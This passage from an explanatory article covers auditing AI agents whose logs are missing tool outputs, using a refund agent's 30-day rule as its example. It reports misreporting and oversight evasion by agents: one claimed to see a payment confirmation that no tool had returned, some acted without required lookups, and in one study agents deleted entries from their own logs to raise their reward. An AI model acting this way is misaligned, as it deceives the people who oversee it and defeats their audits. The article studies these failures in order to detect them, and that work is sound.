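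The rules also permit a good deal of inference. US courts presume that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrived in the usual time unless someone produces evidence that it didn't. Federal Rule of Evidence 406 allows an organization's routine practice as evidence of what it did on a particular occasion. An auditor could reason similarly if the surviving transcript showed that the parcel left the warehouse 50 days before the refund and the courier usually took three days. The parcel would then have arrived about 47 days before the refund, and the refund would be too late even if delivery had taken an extra week.

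A reader can check the basis for this inference, unlike that of the reconstructed record. The supplier could dispute it by showing that customs had held the parcel for a month, which would put the refund within the limit. The auditor should therefore give the dispatch date, the usual delivery time and the resulting estimate, instead of putting a finished order record in the transcript.

Financial auditors also accept estimates, such as the share of a bank's loans that customers won't repay. ISA 540 requires them to evaluate the methods, data and assumptions behind such figures. But these estimates usually concern amounts nobody can know exactly when the company prepares its accounts. The delivery date was already in the order database when the agent looked it up, so the auditor should first try to obtain it.

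Disclosing the basis of an inference helps only if someone has the access and the motive to challenge it. In court, the supplier has a lawyer who can question the shop's evidence. In an internal audit, the employee responsible for the agent may see only the verdict, and nobody else may have a reason to object. Financial audits have no opposing lawyer either, but PCAOB standards require auditors to document their work so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can follow it.

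An internal audit may also become evidence. If the shop sues the supplier over the refund, the supplier can ask for the original transcript, the reconstructed record and the prompt that produced it. The supplier's lawyer can then question the person who ran the pipeline about where the delivery date came from.

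## Testing a pipeline and wording its verdicts

A company that has a model fill in missing outputs can measure its own error rates, without waiting for published ones, by running a masking test in which it hides outputs it already has. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) outlines a similar experiment for agent audits in general but has not carried it out. It involves planting known violations in fully recorded runs, deleting fields or whole records, counting correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of violation, and measuring the time per check.

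### Running a masking test

The shop could test its refund audit in seven steps:

1. Collect complete transcripts and have people label each run "violation" or "no violation" from the true outputs, without seeing the judge's verdict.
2. Examine the incomplete transcripts that the pipeline usually receives. Note which tools' outputs are missing, whether they are absent or cut short, and whether several disappear together.
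3. Hide outputs in the complete transcripts in the same pattern.
4. Have different people read the masked transcripts and decide whether the remaining evidence still settles the rule. If a shipping notice gives the delivery date, it does. If nothing gives the date, the correct verdict is "undetermined".
5. Reconstruct the hidden outputs with the pipeline's usual model and prompt.
6. Have the judge read each masked run in three versions, in separate conversations: with the true output, with the reconstruction, and with a notice that the output is missing.
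7. Check whether each reconstructed delivery date is right and whether it falls on the right side of the 30-day limit. Then compare the verdicts with the labels.

A test that hides outputs at random can give misleadingly good results. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a related method, which uses the overlap between several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions none of them recorded. When simulated faults deleted records one by one, the method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true number 95 percent of the time. This fell to 56 percent when the faults deleted 12 consecutive actions together, and to 19 percent when losses were a fifth higher among actions that one of the logs couldn't record. In that last case the intervals were barely wider, so nothing in the results indicated the problem.

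Reconstruction could fail in a similar way. If an outage removes the order lookup, the eligibility check and the refund tool's reply together, the model can't use one of them to infer another. A random mask would usually leave the neighboring outputs in place.

The shop should also confirm that each mask hides something that matters. When Kaynar and colleagues tested agents with incomplete tool outputs, their software left the output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it intervened, sometimes because the real output had only one row. Runs like these would make a pipeline look more accurate than it is. Truncated and absent outputs need separate results, because the model can infer more from half an order record than from an empty field.

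Labels should be based on what happened, not on a model's opinion of the transcript. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs into types of behavior, and the models agreed on only 67 percent. When the same models compared the agents' final answers with the known truth, they agreed on 94 percent. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how agents handle different tool interfaces, takes its labels from the state stored in the back-end system. Using the stored state matters when a service makes a change but its reply gets lost. If a mask hides the refund tool's reply, the label for whether the refund went through should come from the payment records.

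Even 1,000 transcripts may contain only a handful of violations. The shop could plant more, as Mohammadi did, and replay the calls so that every later output still comes from the real tools. It should report those runs separately, since planted violations may differ from the ones its agent commits.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 3.6 percent. If 5 percent of runs were faulty and the false alarm rate were that high, only 55 percent of the judge's flags would be correct.

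Complete transcripts may also come from easier cases, since outputs may go missing more often in harder ones. To check, the shop can recover some outputs that really did go missing, for instance from its order database, and score the pipeline on those runs too.

### A worked example with 1,000 runs

Suppose the shop has 1,000 complete runs and hides the delivery date in 300 of them. The other 700 stay unchanged, so the judge reads them only once. The table gives hypothetical results for all 1,000.

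| Verdict with the true output | No violation with the reconstruction | Violation with the reconstruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 908 | 42 | 950 |
| Violation | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 926 | 74 | 1,000 |

Reconstruction changes 60 verdicts, or 6 percent, with 42 going from clean to violation and 18 from violation to clean. This raises the measured violation rate from 5.0 to 7.4 percent.

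McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the imbalance between 42 and 18. It uses only the runs whose verdicts changed, because the others carry no information about the direction of the changes. If both directions were equally likely, about 30 of the 60 changes would go each way. The test statistic is

(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 576 / 60 = 9.6

Chance alone would give a value this large about once in 500 tests, so this pipeline probably produces more new violations than it removes.

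The net increase of 2.4 points understates the damage because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The judge would have cleared 42 of the 74 flagged runs (57 percent) if it had read the true outputs, and it missed 18 of the 50 violations (36 percent) that it had found with them. If 30 verdicts had changed in each direction, the measured rate would have stayed at 5 percent and McNemar's statistic would have been zero, even though 60 runs would have received a different verdict.

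The 6 percent figure depends on how many runs have gaps. All 60 changes occurred in the 300 masked runs, so reconstruction changed the verdict in 20 percent of the runs where the pipeline used it. If half of the shop's transcripts had such gaps, about 10 percent of all verdicts would change.

Reconstruction may not have caused all of these changes, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) asked a judge for each verdict five times, changing only the order of the passages, partly to see how much its answers varied. The shop could have its judge read the true version twice and count how many verdicts differ.

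The test needs human labels because the judge may also be wrong when it has the true output. If the labels show that five of the 60 changes corrected a mistake, the other 55 made a correct verdict wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues report their results this way. They replaced judges' verdicts with those of a more elaborate procedure whenever it reached a decision. Accuracy rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, but the procedure overturned four or five of every 100 correct verdicts. The labels also provide the error rates needed to correct the measured violation rate, as long as the masks match the real gaps.

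The version with the gap marked shows what the shop would get without reconstruction. Suppose the judge returns "undetermined" for 240 of the 300 masked runs and decides the other 60. Suppose also that ten of those 60 verdicts differ from the ones it gave with the true output. The shop would then have ten changed verdicts and 240 open cases, instead of the 60 changed verdicts it got with reconstruction.

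Xu found that judges tend to reach a verdict too often even when they are allowed to decline, so a real judge might leave fewer cases open. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, their procedures still decided 7 to 14 percent of the claims. They don't count all of these decisions as errors, because a model's training data may include facts about a well-known claim. That data is very unlikely to include when one customer's parcel arrived, so a similar rate in the refund audit would be more worrying.

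### Reporting a violation rate without guessing

A real audit has no true outputs to compare with, but it can still report a range for the violation rate. Suppose the shop audits 200 runs. It has complete evidence for 150, which include 12 violations, and lacks the delivery date for the other 50. The rate is lowest if all 50 followed the rule and highest if none did:

12 / 200 = 6 percent

(12 + 50) / 200 = 31 percent

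A rate of 12 out of 150, or 8 percent, applies to all 200 runs only if the gaps in evidence are unrelated to violations, which the shop can't assume.

Readers can also test their own assumptions about the 50 incomplete runs. If a share r of them broke the rule, the overall violation rate is (12 + 50r) / 200, which is 11 percent when r is 20 percent and 16 percent when r is 40 percent.

The range covers only these 200 runs. If they are a random sample of a larger set, sampling error widens the range to roughly 3 to 38 percent. Even a wide range can answer some questions. If the shop tolerates violations in at most 5 percent of runs, these 200 exceeded that limit regardless of what the missing records contained.

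Recovering some of the dates narrows the range. Suppose the auditor picks 20 of the 50 gaps at random, obtains the courier's records and finds four late refunds. The range for the 200 runs shrinks to 8 to 23 percent. Because the choice was random, the auditor can estimate that about 20 percent of the other 30 were late, which gives an overall rate of about 11 percent. That estimate is rough because only 20 were checked, and it would be biased if the auditor had checked only the runs that looked suspicious.

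Theodoro's paper gives an example of how to report exclusions. In the main test, the method's confidence intervals contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 97 percent. The paper excludes another 23 runs that failed checks on the experiment itself, many of them around the time the laptop was asleep or running on battery. Theodoro also reports the result with every excluded run counted as a failure, which is 269 of 300, or 90 percent. The test passed its preset standard on the 277 runs, but the paper describes the result on all 300 as "not shown".

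An audit should also separate "undetermined" from "not applicable". *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. If an agent never sent an email, the judge marked the question of whether the email leaked data as not applicable. The researchers left such answers out of the safety score but reported how common they were, because an agent that fails early can otherwise look safe. In one set of tests, 19.1 percent of one agent's safety criteria were marked not applicable.

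In the refund audit, a run without a refund is "not applicable" and can't have broken the 30-day rule. A refund with no delivery date is "undetermined" because it may have broken the rule, so it counts toward the upper limit on violations.

These calculations assume that the shop knows about every run. Even an intact log may omit events, so the shop should compare its transcripts with the payment system's list of refunds and count any refund without a transcript as an undetermined case.

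### Repeating a reconstruction

A pipeline can reconstruct the same output many times and check whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses disagreement between answers to find claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they can change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the target of a cancer drug sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

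Suppose the model reconstructs the order lookup 20 times and gives delivery dates from 3 to 55 days before the refund, with 13 inside the limit and seven outside. These results show that the transcript doesn't lead the model to one answer. The split reflects the model's tendencies and the wording of the prompt, so the auditor can't conclude that there is a 65 percent chance the refund was on time.

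Agreement is harder to interpret. All 20 reconstructions might give 12 days because they copy the agent's message. The auditor can test this by removing the message and running the reconstructions again. If the results then range from 4 to 25 days, the message explains why they agreed on 12. Yet all 20 would still put the refund within the limit, perhaps because they rest on the model's assumption that a shop's agent wouldn't have paid a late one, which is what the audit is supposed to check.

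*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats each time it answers the same question. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but at least as many consistent ones. The study tested four types of detection method, and all of them had trouble finding the consistent errors.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance, especially if both are generally accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

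Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the rate is about 4.2 percent, and with a correlation of 0.26 it is about 3.3 percent.

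Gorbett and colleagues measured those average correlations within and between families of models, using a classifier applied to the models' internal activity. Choosing models from different families lowered the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another classifier the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. When they compared the models' written answers instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

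They also propose asking the model about a claim and its opposite separately, a check that needs no labels. A model that accepts both "the parcel arrived within 30 days of the refund" and "the parcel arrived more than 30 days before the refund" must be wrong about one of them. But a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one passes the check.

The masking test can show how reliable agreement is in a particular pipeline. The shop would take the masked runs in which all 20 reconstructions agreed and count how often the agreed delivery date was right. If it was right 70 percent of the time, the shop would have reason not to treat unanimous answers as fact.

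### What the agent knew when it acted

A missing output can prevent a verdict on one rule but not on another. The refund transcript doesn't show whether the refund was late, but it may show whether the agent made the required checks before paying. Two methods evaluate an agent by the information it had obtained.

*Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* introduces APIFault, which makes a lookup fail when the agent needs it for a later database change, while keeping the task, tools, simulated customer and scoring the same. APIFault examines what the agent changes after the first failed lookup. A change counts as supported only if it is based on a successful tool output or on information that the rules allow the customer to supply, so an agent can't justify a change by asserting a fact it never obtained.

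In airline tasks from τ²-bench, agents that tried to recover from the failure could complete the task while making unsupported changes. Policies that required agents to stop, hand the case to a person, or check again reduced these changes, but also made the agents less autonomous or sent more cases elsewhere.

Under APIFault's standard, the refund agent's "12 days ago" wouldn't count as support for the refund it paid. But an auditor can't simply apply that standard to an incomplete transcript. In APIFault the lookup fails, so the agent lacks the information, whereas the refund agent received the order record and the record is missing only from the shop's log. If the auditor treated every missing output as missing support, every agent with a damaged log would appear to have acted without grounds.

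Baek and colleagues found a case where the record did show that support was missing. An agent booking a flight clicked "Pay" and said it could see a message confirming payment. No tool output contained one, and the next view of the page still showed the payment form. The agent later claimed to see the reservation details too, and added two flights to a calendar.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that skip a required check and still get the right result. For example, an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says she booked this morning. The agent cancels the flight without looking up the booking. If she told the truth, the final database is correct and the run passes an ordinary test.

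The researchers used ToolGuard, a system that turns written policies into code for checking an agent's actions. For every call that changed data, they ran the relevant code and noted which lookups it needed. They then searched the earlier part of the run for each lookup or another that would have provided the same information. If they found neither, they concluded that the agent had acted without enough information.

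The test covered six models, with 200 airline runs each. Among the runs in which the agent changed data, 8 to 17 percent, depending on the model, reached the correct result without a required check. GPT5-chat had the highest rate, 17.3 percent. Agents most often skipped checking that a flight was available before moving a customer onto it.

These rates depend heavily on the program that searches the transcripts. One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand and found such cases in 7 percent of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex also found every case, but it raised so many false alarms that it reported rates of 17 and 20 percent for the two agents tested. The researchers chose Claude's code for the main results because of its performance on these labeled runs, so it may be less accurate on others.

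In the refund case, a similar search would show that the agent looked up the order before the payment. The auditor could report the lookup but say that compliance with the 30-day limit is undetermined. Even the finding about the lookup needs care, because the missing reply might have been an error message.

Rabinovich and colleagues also tried having a language model work out what a lookup would have returned. They instructed the model to copy values only from earlier tool outputs, ignore the customer's statements, leave every other field empty, and explain which outputs it had used. This is a much safer form of reconstruction. For the refund, the model might copy the order number from another output, but it would leave the delivery date blank. The researchers measured how well this method found skipped checks, but they did not measure whether the copied values were right.

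### Rules for issuing and wording verdicts

The judge should decide each rule from observed evidence before it receives any reconstruction. If that evidence fits both a compliant run and a violation, the verdict should be "undetermined". Zhao proves that any other verdict risks an error, because a judge can't tell a late refund from a timely one if their transcripts are identical.

Every inferred item needs a label that marks it as an inference and gives its basis. The pipeline should keep these items in a separate file, so that neither the judge nor a later reader can mistake one for a tool output. The table gives suggested wording for four versions of the refund case.

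| Evidence of the delivery date | Verdict | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The order system's own log | Violation | "The agent paid the refund 47 days after delivery, 17 days past the limit. Source: order system log." |
| A dispatch notice from 50 days before the refund, and the courier's usual delivery time | Violation, marked as inferred | "The refund was probably late. We estimate delivery 47 days earlier from the dispatch notice and the courier's usual time of three days. We have no delivery record." |
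| The agent's message to the customer | Undetermined | "The agent wrote that the order had arrived 12 days earlier. The order system's reply is missing, so we could not check this. The courier's delivery scan would settle it." |
| A model's reconstruction | Undetermined | "We have no evidence of the delivery date. The courier's delivery scan would settle it." |

The wording for an undetermined case names the record that would settle it, as Zhao recommends. It gives the reason for not reaching a conclusion, as a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion does. Zhao would also report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, whether or not the agent broke a rule.

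The claim "our agent never pays late refunds" covers all of the agent's runs, so one proven late refund contradicts it, even if 50 other records are missing. To support the claim, the shop needs evidence about every refund. If the 150 complete runs contained no violations and the other 50 lacked delivery dates, the claim would still be undetermined.

Software should enforce these rules, because instructions to a model may not be enough. In *PRIME* (2026), agents based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept stating conclusions that their evidence didn't support, even when their prompt told them to verify first. The rate stayed between about 20 and 27 percent as the agents received more information, and fell to zero only when code blocked such conclusions. An audit pipeline could require the judge to cite a transcript entry for each decisive fact, and it could reject any verdict that cites a reconstruction.

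Kaynar and colleagues had a similar experience with a program that monitors agents. In an early version, they asked a language model whether each answer was made up. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They replaced that question with a series of checks, mostly in code, such as whether any of the main values in an answer appeared in a tool output. With the new monitor, which also gave the agents advice during the run, the share of made-up answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Checking whether a value appears in a tool output doesn't show whether the agent copied the right one, but it would catch a delivery date that appears nowhere in the observed outputs.

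Reconstructions are still useful for planning further inquiries. A model could list the replies that fit the surviving transcript, such as one reporting a recent delivery, an old delivery or an error, and name the record that would distinguish between them. It could also suggest which cases to check first. Since models tend to reconstruct ordinary replies, the shop should also choose some cases at random, or it may never check the violations that look most normal.

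### The cost of leaving verdicts open

If nothing happens after a verdict of "undetermined", an agent could gain from gaps in its own record. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their logs when asked to, and also unasked when it raised their reward. An operator who wants a low violation rate has a similar reason not to fix a faulty log.

The upper limit of the reported range offers some protection against an agent that hides violations. If the agent in the 200-run audit deleted the delivery dates from all 12 known violations, those runs would become undetermined. The lower limit would fall from 6 percent to zero, but the upper limit would stay at 31 percent because it counts undetermined runs as violations. Deleting the records of compliant runs would raise the upper limit. Agents therefore gain nothing by hiding violations if a shop judges them by the upper limit.

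That policy can be unfair to an agent whose records disappeared in a storage failure. It also shouldn't turn any individual gap into a finding of misconduct. The shop could set a separate limit on the share of undetermined runs and investigate when an agent exceeds it. A system outside the agent's control could also keep a second record of every refund.

Undetermined verdicts also create work. In the 1,000-run example, marking the gaps produced 240 undetermined cases, which would take 60 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Reconstruction would avoid that work but change 50 more verdicts, so marking the gaps requires about 1.2 hours of review for each changed verdict it avoids. That may be worthwhile if a supplier could lose its contract over a false violation, but not if the only consequence is a $5 refund. The shop could review the large cases and leave the small ones undetermined.

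A very cautious procedure can also fail to decide cases that the evidence settles. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which two models proposed findings, a third checked them, and code derived the verdict. It reached no verdict on almost half of 300 claims, although the relevant evidence was present. On its own, it was right on 153 to 164 claims, while the best single judge was right on 186. The masking test should therefore count unnecessary "undetermined" verdicts as well as wrong decisions.

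Reviewers can settle a case only if the evidence survives somewhere else. If the order database, the courier's records and the customer's emails are all gone, the refund will remain undetermined however long someone spends on it. The shop should find out early which records its reviewers need most often, so that it can keep them.
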